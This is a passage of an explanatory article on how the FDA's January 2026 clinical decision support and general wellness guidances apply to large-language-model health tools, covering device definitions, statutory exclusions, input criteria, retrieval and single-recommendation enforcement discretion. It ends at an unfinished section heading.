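# Generative AI health tools under the FDA's January 2026 guidances on decision support and wellness products

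## How US law decides whether health software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which range from tongue depressors and pacemakers to some software. In January 2026 it revised two documents explaining which health software it treats as a device. One covers clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about their patients. The other covers wellness products, such as fitness trackers and relaxation apps. Companies now offer tools for both purposes built on large language models (LLMs), the generative AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but neither document contains rules specific to LLMs. Whether an LLM tool needs the FDA's permission before sale therefore depends on the general definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the list of software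 that Congress excluded from that definition in 2016, and the FDA's explanation of how it interprets that list and when it will choose not to enforce device requirements.

### Devices and intended use

*Definitions; generally*, in the U.S. Code, defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or "other similar or related article" whose purpose is to diagnose disease or other conditions, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. It excludes articles that work mainly through chemical action in the body, as most drugs do. Its list of articles does not include software, but the FDA has long regulated programs that have one of these purposes, and it restates that position at the start of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) ("the decision support guidance").

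Purpose here means intended use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses*, this is the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say about the product, its design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. Claims usually matter most. The FDA's wellness guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), has pairs of claims that show how a change in wording can change a product's category. An app with breathing exercises can be a general wellness product if the company offers it to promote relaxation or manage stress, but not if the company offers it to help treat an anxiety disorder. Similarly, helping users lose weight is a wellness claim, but treating obesity is not.

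The rules a medical device must meet depend on its risk. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sorts devices into three classes, from class I, where general rules on matters such as labeling and manufacturing give enough assurance of safety, to class III, which holds the highest-risk devices. There are three routes through premarket review, the FDA's examination of a device before its maker may sell it. The most common is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act, in which the maker notifies the FDA and shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on the market. If there is no such device and the product's risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for De Novo classification. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new type of device, and later makers can compare their own products with the first one. Class III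 devices generally need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Many low-risk devices need no premarket review, though their makers still have other duties.

### What Congress took out in 2016

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device on December 13, 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act became law. The Act added section 520(o), which lists five purposes that keep a software function from being a device. The first four are administering a health facility, such as billing, scheduling and inventory; encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease; serving as an electronic patient record; and storing, transferring or displaying laboratory results and other device data. The exclusions for records and data don't cover interpretation,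 so they can apply to a program that displays a patient's chart but not to one that analyzes the chart to reach a diagnosis.

Analysis of that kind has to qualify, if at all, under the fifth exclusion, for decision support. The FDA divides its wording into four criteria:

1. The function must not "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image", a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
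2. Its purpose must be "displaying, analyzing, or printing medical information", whether about one patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It must serve for "supporting or providing recommendations to a health care professional" about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It must enable that professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that he or she does not "rely primarily" on them in deciding about a patient.

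A function that meets all four criteria is non-device decision support, and this exclusion does not apply if it fails any of them. Because the statute covers only recommendations to a health care professional, software that advises patients or their caregivers cannot qualify. Congress also preserved the FDA's authority to regulate software that meets the statutory test for class III, whatever its purpose, and software used in making and transfusing blood products.

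The exclusions apply to individual software functions, not whole products. If a hospital program both books appointments and looks for tumors in CT scans, the FDA cannot regulate the booking function as a device, but it may review the scan function and consider how the booking function affects it. This distinction matters considerably more for a product that users can ask for almost anything than it did for software that did one or two things.

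### Excluded, unenforced or regulated

Statute and guidance together leave any piece of health software in one of three positions.

Some software is not a device, either because it never met the definition, like an activity monitor that nobody markets for a medical purpose, or because Congress excluded it. In one example from the decision support guidance, software uses the asthma diagnosis and demographic details in a patient's medical record to list FDA-approved treatments for a doctor. This software is excluded provided the doctor can also review the basis for the list. The FDA cannot require premarket review of a software function that is not a device, or apply its other device rules to it.

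The FDA has said it will not enforce the device rules against some other software that is, or may be, a device. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion, and it makes up most of the wellness guidance. The FDA "does not intend to examine" low-risk wellness products to find out whether they are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the rules. The rules it lists cover registering the company and listing the product, notifying the FDA before marketing, labeling, manufacturing quality, and reporting injuries and malfunctions. Without that examination, a product's legal status can stay unsettled. The guidance describes apps that play soothing music or record workouts as "not a device function". It does not describe in this way an app that reminds people to stay out of strong sun and so may help reduce their risk of skin cancer, a claim that comes close to preventing disease. While the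 policy lasts, whether such an app is a device makes no practical difference to its maker. The FDA also states that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

The FDA actively regulates the remaining software as a device. An older FDA list of examples describes it as software whose failure to work as intended would put a patient's safety at risk. One example is a program that searches a patient's medical information for signs of stroke or sepsis and sounds an alarm. Makers of such software must meet all the requirements that the FDA waives for wellness products, including premarket review unless the type of device is exempt.

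Small design changes can alter how the FDA treats a product. For example, software that suggests antibiotics to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier courses of antibiotics can fall within the exclusion if it offers several options and explains them well enough. If it names one drug because only one is clinically appropriate, the FDA regards it as outside the exclusion but does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. If it also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will regulate it.

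Excluded products and products under enforcement discretion both reach the market without review, but an exclusion gives their makers more legal security. An exclusion is part of a statute, so the FDA cannot end it just by changing its policy. For decision support, the agency would have to find that serious harm is likely and issue a formal order after public comment. Enforcement discretion only describes what the agency intends to do, and a revised guidance can end it. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) noted that the FDA could have read the statute more generously and treated single-recommendation software as excluded. They could not see why it chose enforcement discretion instead, since developers get the same result, but they pointed out that this choice leaves the agency free to start enforcing the requirements later.

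Congress set the wording of the exclusion in 2016, but the FDA interpreted it more permissively in its 2026 guidance than in its 2022 guidance. A developer whose product fits the plain words of the statute is therefore more secure than one who depends on the FDA's current reading of a doubtful phrase, even though the agency considers neither product a device.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019) provides that guidance documents create no enforceable rights or responsibilities for the public or the FDA. A company may take a different approach if that approach complies with the statute and regulations. For instance, it could try to satisfy Criterion 4 with disclosures other than those the FDA recommends. Agency staff, however, may depart from guidance only with "appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence", so companies plan around guidance because it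 is good evidence of how the agency will behave.

### How the FDA issued the two guidances

Commissioner Marty Makary announced both revisions on January 6, 2026, at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas and in a video on X. He said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation" and "promote innovation". In *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*, Al-Faruque (2026) reported that Makary said investors want predictability. Where companies do not claim that a product is medical grade, Makary said, "let's let the market decide", with doctors choosing which competing products to recommend. He also argued that the FDA's old model does not suit software that keeps improving after release.

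The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026), noted that Makary had promised a "new regulatory framework for AI". *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reported a plan to eliminate at least half of the agency's guidances on software and digital health. The FDA withdrew one such guidance, its 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, on January 7, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The decision support guidance still lists a document with that title among the policies the FDA intends to be consistent with, with a link to the website of an international forum of device regulators.

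The FDA published both revisions without first asking for public comment, and lawyers objected to the procedure as well as to some of the substance. Under the agency's rule on guidance, Level 1 guidance covers first interpretations of a statute, changes in interpretation or policy "of more than a minor nature", and complex scientific or highly controversial issues. The FDA must publish a draft of Level 1 guidance and invite comments before finalizing it, unless it determines that prior participation is "not feasible or appropriate". Level 2 guidance covers existing practices and minor changes, and the FDA may put it into effect at once and take comments afterwards.

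Arnold & Porter inferred from the lack of a comment period that the FDA had treated the January 6 revisions as Level 2. The firm thought the size of the revisions and Makary's description of them suggested Level 1, and it found no sign that the agency had determined that comment was unfeasible or inappropriate. Opponents might therefore challenge the guidances in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Gonzalez and Newberger also called the procedure unusual for changes that were more than minor.

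Arnold & Porter acknowledged that the same facts could support the opposite inference, that the FDA skipped public comment because it had changed little despite the fanfare. Other firms gave this reading some support. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) denied that the decision support revision was a "fundamental deregulatory shift". Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) did not find "wholesale revisions" in either document, and noted that the FDA's online town hall about the wellness guidance on February 11 lasted less than half an hour.

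These assessments do not answer the procedural objection, because the test under the rule is whether a change is more than minor, not whether it is fundamental. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single specific recommendation was a device on that ground alone. The new policy spares some of this software from every device requirement, which is hard to call a minor change. The way the FDA issued the revisions is also somewhat at odds with the predictability Makary promised investors, because a later commissioner could cite it as a precedent for tightening the policy the same way. Anyone may still comment on either document, but the FDA warns that it may not act on comments until it next revises the text.

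On January 29 the FDA replaced the decision support guidance with a corrected version. It deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making on two pages, which the document's history table lists as a "minor correction" under Level 2 procedures. The January 6 revision had moved most of the discussion of urgency from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, and the deletion made a leftover passage consistent with that change. The correction did not exempt any urgent tools from review. The FDA still holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the recommendation.

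### Artificial intelligence in the guidances

Although Makary presented the revisions as a way to promote AI, the wellness guidance does not mention it and the decision support guidance mentions it only once. Gonzalez and Newberger were therefore slightly wrong to write that neither guidance specifically mentions AI. The mention comes in the advice on Criterion 4, where the FDA recommends that developers summarize the general approach behind their software's recommendations and gives four examples: meta-analysis of clinical studies, an expert panel, statistical modeling and "AI/ML techniques" (ML stands for machine learning). This shows that the FDA does not regard the use of AI as disqualifying in itself, and that AI software has to meet the same test as software built by a panel of experts. But it does not show how an LLM could meet that test, and neither document mentions generative AI.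 Honigman still counted the makers of AI chatbots among the companies likely to benefit from the new flexibility on decision support. An FDA advisory committee had discussed such chatbots in November 2025, two months before the guidances.

An LLM is a model trained on very large amounts of text, and often on images and sound, to predict what comes next in a sequence. It composes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. Older decision support software mostly works within limits that its developers set beforehand. A drug-interaction checker, for example, looks up two or more drug names in a database and returns the known interactions. The same names produce the same warnings until somebody updates the database, and a tester can compare each warning with its source. An LLM, by contrast, accepts a loosely worded question, a pasted laboratory report or a patient's entire chart. It may answer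 differently when the user repeats or rephrases a question, and its developer cannot list the possible answers in advance. In one conversation, a doctor might ask it to summarize a chart, propose a diagnosis, draft a letter to an insurer and suggest ways to sleep better. Under section 520(o), those requests can involve four different exclusions, each with its own conditions.

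## What the software may take in: medical information, images and signals

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the data that decision support software takes in. The FDA reads them together, treating images, signals and patterns as typical device inputs and medical information as the input of non-device decision support. Software that analyzes an image, signal or pattern remains a device, no matter how cautious or well explained its recommendations are.

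### Images, signals and patterns

The FDA's definition of medical images includes those that CT, MRI, ultrasound and X-ray machines produce to view part of the body, and those taken for a medical purpose, such as a dermatologist's photographs. It also includes images taken for other reasons if software analyzes them for a medical purpose, such as a beach snapshot in which an app examines a mole.

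Obtaining a signal normally requires either an in vitro diagnostic device or a "signal acquisition system". An in vitro diagnostic device tests a sample such as blood and produces an electrical or light response that software turns into a result. A signal acquisition system measures something in, on or outside the body for a medical purpose, as the leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG) do. A pattern consists of "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal or from a signal acquisition system. ECG waveforms, genetic sequences and successive readings from a continuous glucose monitor are all patterns, but routine vital signs from separate clinic visits generally are not.

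Software fails Criterion 1 if it interprets the clinical relevance of any of these or does more basic work on them, such as enhancing a scan, measuring a nodule or calculating a potassium level from a laboratory instrument's raw response. But the finished result of that work is usually medical information. Software that uses the same fact about a patient can therefore pass or fail depending on the form in which it receives that fact, as these pairs from the guidance show.

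| Subject | Medical information | Image, signal or pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Breast lesion | A radiologist's report of a "BIRADS category 4 lesion" (a suspicious finding) | The scan |
| Blood glucose | One laboratory result, such as 95 mg/dL | Readings from a continuous monitor |
| Heart rhythm | An ECG report on which a professional has noted signs of atrial fibrillation | The ECG waveform |
| Tumor genetics | The mutation that an FDA-authorized test reported | A variant call format file, which lists the variants a sequencing machine found |

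In three of these pairs, a professional or an authorized test has interpreted the raw data before the information reaches the software. The FDA does not give this as its reason, but it would explain why the agency also accepts a summary of the output of legally marketed image-analysis software ("twelve CAD annotations are present"). Software that has not been through FDA review can thus work from the findings of reviewed software that reads the scan. A device's results generally count as medical information only when used consistently with its labeling. In the mutation example, the patient has the cancer for which the manufacturer validated the test.

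This explanation does not fit the glucose pair, because each reading from a continuous monitor is a finished number, like the laboratory's. The readings are a pattern because there are so many of them.

### How many measurements make a pattern

The FDA acknowledges "a continuum between a single sample and a continuous sample" and gives examples rather than a numerical cutoff. Software may interpret the daily results of a basic metabolic panel, a common set of blood tests, and suggest intravenous fluids for a hospital patient. It may also use the average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease. But software is analyzing a pattern if it checks hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings for signs of deterioration, checks a glucose monitor's output every 30 minutes, or reads five successive intervals between heartbeats.

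Another example suggests that software may take in daily vital signs. It describes software that uses daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital care. The FDA regards this software as a device, but only because it fails Criterion 3 or 4. The agency tells readers to assume that an example satisfies any criterion it does not mention, so daily readings of this kind apparently do not count as a pattern.

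One example complicates a simple division between acceptable daily readings and unacceptable hourly ones. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of tests over 24 hours for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, fails Criterion 1. Each laboratory result would be medical information by itself. The software may fail because the tests are close together or because it reads the results as a curve, but the guidance does not specify which. It also has no example of readings taken every four or eight hours.

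Lawyers had complained about this uncertainty before. Skadden's *Key Questions Remain Despite FDA Attempts To Clarify Guidance* (2023) interpreted the 2022 guidance as treating even a series of test results as a pattern or signal. An article in the National Law Review objected that the FDA had not meaningfully explained how many blood pressure results, for example, software could analyze before it became a device. The 2026 text is more favorable to separate measurements, though Gonzalez and Newberger consider it more a clarification than a real change, because the 2022 version already mentioned the continuum. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's bulletin, goes further, concluding that software relying solely on discrete measurements generally qualifies as non-device decision support. That seems too generous, because the FDA wrote only that such measurements do not "by themselves"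 make a pattern, and the troponin example shows that a few of them together can.

### Medical information and accepted sources

The FDA defines medical information about a patient as information used in, or related to, the patient's care. Symptoms, demographic details, discharge summaries and some test results all qualify. In 2022 the agency limited the term to information that "normally is, and generally can be, communicated" in a clinical conversation, and Gonzalez and Newberger recalled that nobody quite knew what that included. In 2026 the agency still refers to clinical conversations but no longer treats them as decisive. Less commonly discussed information can qualify if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to the patient's care and if people can understand it properly in context.

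According to a footnote, such sources generally reflect knowledge widely accepted by the medical or scientific community and supported by scientific evidence. The examples are peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, consensus documents, textbooks, and reference information from accredited medical institutions, government agencies and professional organizations. Similarly, someone must have independently verified that general medical information is accurate, reliable and free of material omissions.

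The guidance applies the relevance condition to software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the software also uses genetic variants without established relevance to the prediction, it becomes a device that the FDA intends to regulate. According to a presentation at the FDA's March 11 town hall, transcribed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), software that uses such variants fails both Criterion 1 and Criterion 2.

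Older software can satisfy this condition more easily than an LLM can. A conventional risk calculator has a fixed list of inputs, and its maker can find a guideline or study that supports each one. An LLM reading a doctor's notes receives whatever the doctor wrote, including the patient's job, a remark about a cousin's illness and the name of an herbal supplement. Gonzalez and Newberger expect the new wording to cover most topics that patients and professionals discuss, so these details probably count as medical information. But the model may also give weight to a detail that no accepted source connects with the diagnosis. The guidance does not settle whether a maker must show that everything in a chart is relevant or only the kinds of data the tool is meant to use. The second interpretation is more practical and fits the statute better, since Criterion 2 depends on what the maker intends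 the software to do.

### Charts, photographs, vital signs and recorded speech

A text-only model that reads charts can meet these criteria most easily, because progress notes, radiologists' reports and individual test results are all medical information. But it can still fail Criterion 1 without processing any images, because electronic charts also store long series of numbers. In the FDA's example of hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, the data can come from the patient's record. A doctor can also paste a variant call format file into a chatbot, since it is plain text.

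Suppose a doctor asks a model how a patient did overnight, and the chart contains hourly vital signs. If the model infers from the readings that the patient is deteriorating and alerts the doctor, it closely matches the FDA's example of a device. If a nurse has written that the patient's heart rate rose after 2 a.m., the model can use that note as medical information, much as it can use a radiologist's report. A model that reports a rising heart rate directly from the numbers, without drawing a clinical conclusion, is harder to classify. The guidance has no example of this, but it states that software measuring an ECG's variation from baseline fails Criterion 1, which suggests that software describing a trend in hourly data could fail too. A cautious developer could give the model only the notes about such readings and withhold the readings themselves.

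Multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text, fail the FDA's criteria more clearly. A model that a doctor asks for a diagnosis from an X-ray or a photograph of a rash is analyzing a medical image, even if it only lists possibilities. The FDA gives the example of software that ranks possible diagnoses by the size, shape or appearance of an abnormality in an image, which it says fails Criteria 1 and 2, without mentioning Criterion 3. The maker of such a tool would generally have to seek premarket review, with few precedents to follow. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

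The definition of a medical image may be too broad for these models. Doctors also photograph printed laboratory reports, faxed letters and handwritten medication lists, and a multimodal model can read them. Taken literally, the rule about images that software analyzes for a medical purpose would cover these photographs. The FDA probably did not mean this, since its examples of images show bodies or specimens, and the same words would be medical information if somebody typed them in. But the guidance does not exclude photographs of documents.

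If a tool can accept images but its maker never promotes it for that use, the ability alone should not make it fail Criterion 1, which covers software "not intended to" analyze them. But a product's design also counts, and an upload button in a product for dermatologists would be fairly strong evidence of intent. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the status of broad tools such as OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' medical questions, as unclear, partly because users can enter almost anything. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by disabling image uploads or by having the model refuse to interpret them.

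Tools that listen to consultations raise a similar problem with sound. The FDA regards software as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection from recorded coughs or recited sentences, because it analyzes a signal or pattern. At the March town hall, somebody asked about software that would analyze voice characteristics in a short recording and make mental health recommendations that a peer-reviewed clinical study had validated. The FDA official answered that it would likely fail Criteria 1 and 2. A published study may support the relevance of an unusual piece of patient information, but apparently it does not make a signal count as medical information.

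Most software that takes in audio from consultations transcribes the speech and drafts a note for the doctor. It uses the sound only to identify the words spoken, which make up a clinical conversation, the FDA's standard example of where medical information appears. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion document for an advisory committee, listed "facilitating clinical documentation" among possible administrative functions. Covington still found it unclear how the FDA views the full range of documentation tools.

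Transcription alone seems unlikely to fail Criterion 1, because the microphone is not measuring anything about the patient's body for a medical purpose. The position changes if a model that works directly on the audio adds to the note that the patient sounds breathless or his speech is slurred, because it is then using the voice much as the cough software does. If the doctor says aloud that the patient is breathless, the model can include that observation without raising this issue. A developer can keep the two uses apart by giving only the transcript to the model that makes recommendations, though the guidance does not discuss this design.

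### Training data and retrieval

Besides the inputs they receive during use, LLMs depend on their training text, which mixes journal articles with advertising, forum posts and fiction. The maker of such a model may never be able to show that its recommendations rest on accepted sources.

The argument that LLM-based software cannot meet Criterion 2 relies on one of the guidance's examples, software that summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis. The FDA will regulate this software if it uses information that nobody can verify and validate as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. At the town hall, the FDA confirmed that the software would then fail Criterion 2. An LLM's training text seems to be this kind of information. In its 2024 discussion document, the FDA acknowledged that developers of generative models "typically cannot know everything about the dataset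 contents" and that a model's output may draw on irrelevant material. It added that the company adapting a model for a product usually did not train it, so the maker of a medical tool may know even less about the data.

The opposing argument is that training data is not an input under Criterion 2, which concerns information that the software displays, analyzes or prints. An LLM analyzes the chart a doctor gives it, whereas the training text was used to develop the model. The FDA addresses development data under Criterion 4, where it recommends describing the data so that professionals can judge whether the data represent their patients. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) also treats access to an LLM's training data as a matter of independent review.

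An example in the guidance supports this view. It describes an algorithm that was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA considers it a device because its maker discloses too little about the inputs, the datasets and the variables that mattered most. These are all failures under Criterion 4, and by the FDA's convention the algorithm meets the other three criteria. So software can learn from data and still meet Criterion 2. Cases from ten clinics are very different from the large part of the internet that LLMs are trained on. But at the town hall the FDA also said that an LLM function "may meet" Criterion 4, an answer that would have little practical value if every LLM failed Criterion 2.

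The second argument fits the structure of the guidance better, but the radiology example is still a problem for it. The FDA wrote that the software in that example "utilizes information" from unverifiable sources, which could include what a model learned in training. When an LLM suggests a rare disease without looking anything up, it must be using some information, and nobody can tell whether that information came from a textbook or a forum. A maker may be able to show through testing that its model's answers nearly always agree with guidelines, but this solves only part of the problem, because the example concerns where information comes from as well as whether it is right.

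Many developers try to solve this with retrieval. The software searches a chosen collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and the model uses those passages to write an answer. If the collection contains only current guidelines, approved drug labeling and peer-reviewed articles, the maker can identify the source and date of every passage. Some of the FDA's examples of non-device software similarly match a patient's details to treatment guidelines or peer-reviewed publications. There is therefore a strong case that an LLM tool that finds relevant passages and quotes them meets Criterion 2.

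The claim becomes weaker as the model does more with what it finds. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis with generative AI, warns that a model may invent a citation, or cite a real source for something the source does not support. In the second case, the collection of sources is respectable, but the statement that reaches the doctor did not come from it. Criterion 4 covers whether the doctor could discover this by checking the citation. It is undecided whether Criterion 2 requires a maker only to choose accepted sources or also to show that the model's statements follow from them.

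The choice of collection also matters. Searching the open web would bring back the original problem, while a hospital's unpublished treatment protocols or a very recent preprint would be harder to judge. Covington noted that the FDA does not address tools that rely on novel data sources or emerging evidence. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, Prof Valmed, an LLM tool that searches a curated collection of guidelines and published literature, received European certification as a medical device in 2025. That certification does not determine its status in the United States, where Congress wrote its own exclusion, but it shows that a tool can use good sources and still be regulated as a device.

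Retrieval also doesn't help when the search returns no relevant passage. Some tools then let the model answer from its training, which leaves them in no better position than an LLM without retrieval for that question. A maker that wants to rely on its sources would do better to have the model decline to answer.

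## One recommendation or several: when software supports a clinician and when it directs one

Criterion 3 requires software to provide or support recommendations to a health professional. The FDA interprets this as covering software that informs or influences the professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. A tool that offers a doctor several treatments to choose from clearly fits that description. A tool that names only one is harder to classify, because its output could be a recommendation or an instruction. The FDA's largest change of 2026 concerns these single-treatment tools.

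### The list requirement of 2022

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA accepted three forms of output under Criterion 3: a list of options, a ranked list of options, and a list of possible next steps. Software failed this criterion if it gave a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", such as a treatment plan for a particular patient. The agency treated risk scores and statements that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease the same way, although neither tells a doctor what to do. It reasoned that people who see a single answer are more likely to accept it without considering other information, a form of automation bias.

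The requirement caused the most trouble when only one option was medically appropriate. If a guideline recommended only one drug for a patient, a developer could name that drug and have the software regulated as a device, or add alternatives that the guideline did not support. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, recalled the complaint that this made developers "engineer artificial choice". Commissioner Makary later said it had forced them to "build dumber software", as Ropes & Gray reported. Adding alternatives could also be less safe than giving a single answer, because a hurried doctor might pick a weaker option.

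Critics also argued that the FDA had gone beyond the statute, which does not mention lists. King & Spalding objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the agency was claiming authority over software that the law's plain language excludes. Senator Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate's health committee, made a similar complaint in an April 2024 letter to the FDA's commissioner (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). He wrote that the guidance "ignores this congressional directive" and asked what evidence of automation bias the agency had reviewed.

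### The petition and the FDA's refusal

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA on February 6, 2023 to withdraw its guidance on clinical decision support. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the coalition had pressed Congress for the 2016 exclusion after the FDA declined its proposals. The coalition argued that software should be exempt from device regulation if it is transparent enough for doctors to reach their own conclusions, a test that does not depend on how many recommendations the software gives. In its view, any mistake would then be a matter for the state boards that oversee medical practice.

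The petition asked the FDA to confirm that software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment pathway, MedTech Dive reported. Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance* summarized the legal argument that nothing in the 2016 Act requires more than one recommendation. The coalition's lawyer, Bradley Merrill Thompson, said companies had to choose between following the guidance and following the statute, and that the petition would help those that chose the statute show they had acted in good faith.

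The FDA denied the petition on January 17, 2025. Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) reported that the agency's main argument on Criterion 3 was that Congress had written "recommendations" in the plural. The FDA responded to the charge that the guidance impeded innovation by saying that innovation means nothing without assurance that devices are safe and effective. On the same day, it denied a separate petition that raised First Amendment objections. It disagreed that the output of decision support software is protected speech and maintained that the guidance would be constitutional even if the output were protected.

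The argument from the plural "recommendations" is not very convincing. A program that gives one recommendation per patient still provides recommendations over time. Criterion 4 also refers to a professional relying on "any of such recommendations", which makes sense whether the doctor sees one or five. The FDA's better argument is that a recommendation differs from an instruction, but that difference depends on how the software presents its answer and what happens next, not only on how many options it lists.

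### What changed in 2026

A year after the denial, the FDA gave the coalition much of what it wanted in practice without accepting its legal argument. The FDA still holds that software giving a specific output or directive fails Criterion 3, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

A tool that recommends only one drug is therefore still outside the exclusion, even when the FDA chooses not to regulate it. If another drug would also have been appropriate, or the tool fails one of the other criteria, the FDA may regulate it as usual.

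Some summaries miss this distinction. Cooley concluded in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that software giving a single recommendation can be non-device decision support. Ranji wrote in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements* that such software "will also not be considered medical devices". Both are right that the maker can sell the product without FDA review, but wrong that it is not a device. Covington and Ropes & Gray both noted that the FDA had not changed its interpretation of the statute.

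The FDA also deleted the 2022 sentence on risk scores, but did not say that risk scores now pass. It included two risk calculators among its examples of software covered by the new policy. This suggests that it still considers risk scores specific outputs but is willing to overlook some of them. Cooley observed that the guidance does not permit risk scoring in every case.

A few examples elsewhere in the guidance fit poorly with the idea that any single specific output fails Criterion 3. The FDA treats software as meeting the criterion if it reminds a doctor that a patient is due for breast cancer screening, or advises canceling a test already ordered. In 2026 it added software that tells a doctor a patient is in the FDA-approved population for a particular cancer drug. Each points to one action or product, and the FDA does not explain why they count as recommendations when naming an antibiotic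 does not. They may pass because they report how a guideline, a record or a drug label applies to the patient, without choosing among treatments. If so, an LLM tool would be more likely to meet the criterion by telling a doctor that the patient matches a drug's approved use than by telling the doctor to prescribe the drug.

### Seven examples and what changes the result

The FDA illustrates the policy with seven kinds of software that give one answer, and follows each with one or two variations that it would regulate. The right-hand column below is partly inference, because the FDA does not give its reasons in this part of the guidance.

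| Software covered by the policy | Variation that the FDA would regulate | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Also uses genetic variants without established relevance | Input |
| | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and patient preferences | Also analyzes PET scans | Input |
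| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |
| Summarizes a radiologist's findings for a radiology or pathology report and recommends a specific diagnosis | Also analyzes the image | Input |
| | Uses information that nobody can trace to accepted sources | Input |
| Suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or just one if the others are highly improbable | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images, waveforms or other signals | Input |
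| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon | Does the same for acute back pain from trauma or another emergency | Urgency |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Input and urgency |
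| | Uses images, genomic data or other sources not accepted for the purpose | Input |

Of the ten variations, seven change the software's inputs, two make the decision urgent, and one does both. None changes the number of appropriate options. The FDA never shows a tool losing the benefit of the policy because it named one drug when another would have been just as good. Developers can therefore use the examples as guides to the other criteria, but can learn little from them about the new condition.

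The variation on differential diagnosis comes closest, because it describes a "definitive" diagnosis, which arguably leaves less room for a doctor's judgment than a likely one. But this tool also analyzes images or signals, which would be enough to make it a device even if it only suggested a likely diagnosis.

Software for urgent decisions remains a regulated device even when only one option is suitable. Another of the FDA's examples is software that uses a patient's record to judge whether the patient is likely to have digoxin poisoning, and indicates treatment with antibody fragments for those at high risk. The FDA considers this decision time-critical, so the software would remain a regulated device even if no other treatment were suitable.

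### The meaning of "clinically appropriate"

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter and Covington both pointed out. The closest it comes to a test is an example on differential diagnosis, in which the software may give a single diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable". This works reasonably well for diagnosis, where usually only one explanation is correct, but less well for treatment, where two drugs can both be good choices for the same patient.

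The policy's wording allows two interpretations. Under the strict one, the policy covers a single recommendation only if no other option would be reasonable for that patient. Under the looser one, the software only has to give one recommendation that is appropriate. The FDA uses the strict form both times it states the policy, "if only one option is clinically appropriate". But it introduces the seven examples as software that provides "only one recommendation that is clinically appropriate", which could have the looser meaning.

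Some of the examples also favor the looser interpretation. A treatment plan for cognitive impairment may combine medication with other decisions about care, and the one in the guidance takes the patient's preferences into account. It would be surprising if only one such plan were ever reasonable. A risk estimate is not an option, so it is hard to apply the question of whether only one option was appropriate. The strict interpretation is still the safer basis for planning because it follows the sentence in which the FDA commits to not enforcing the rules.

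### Report summaries in radiology

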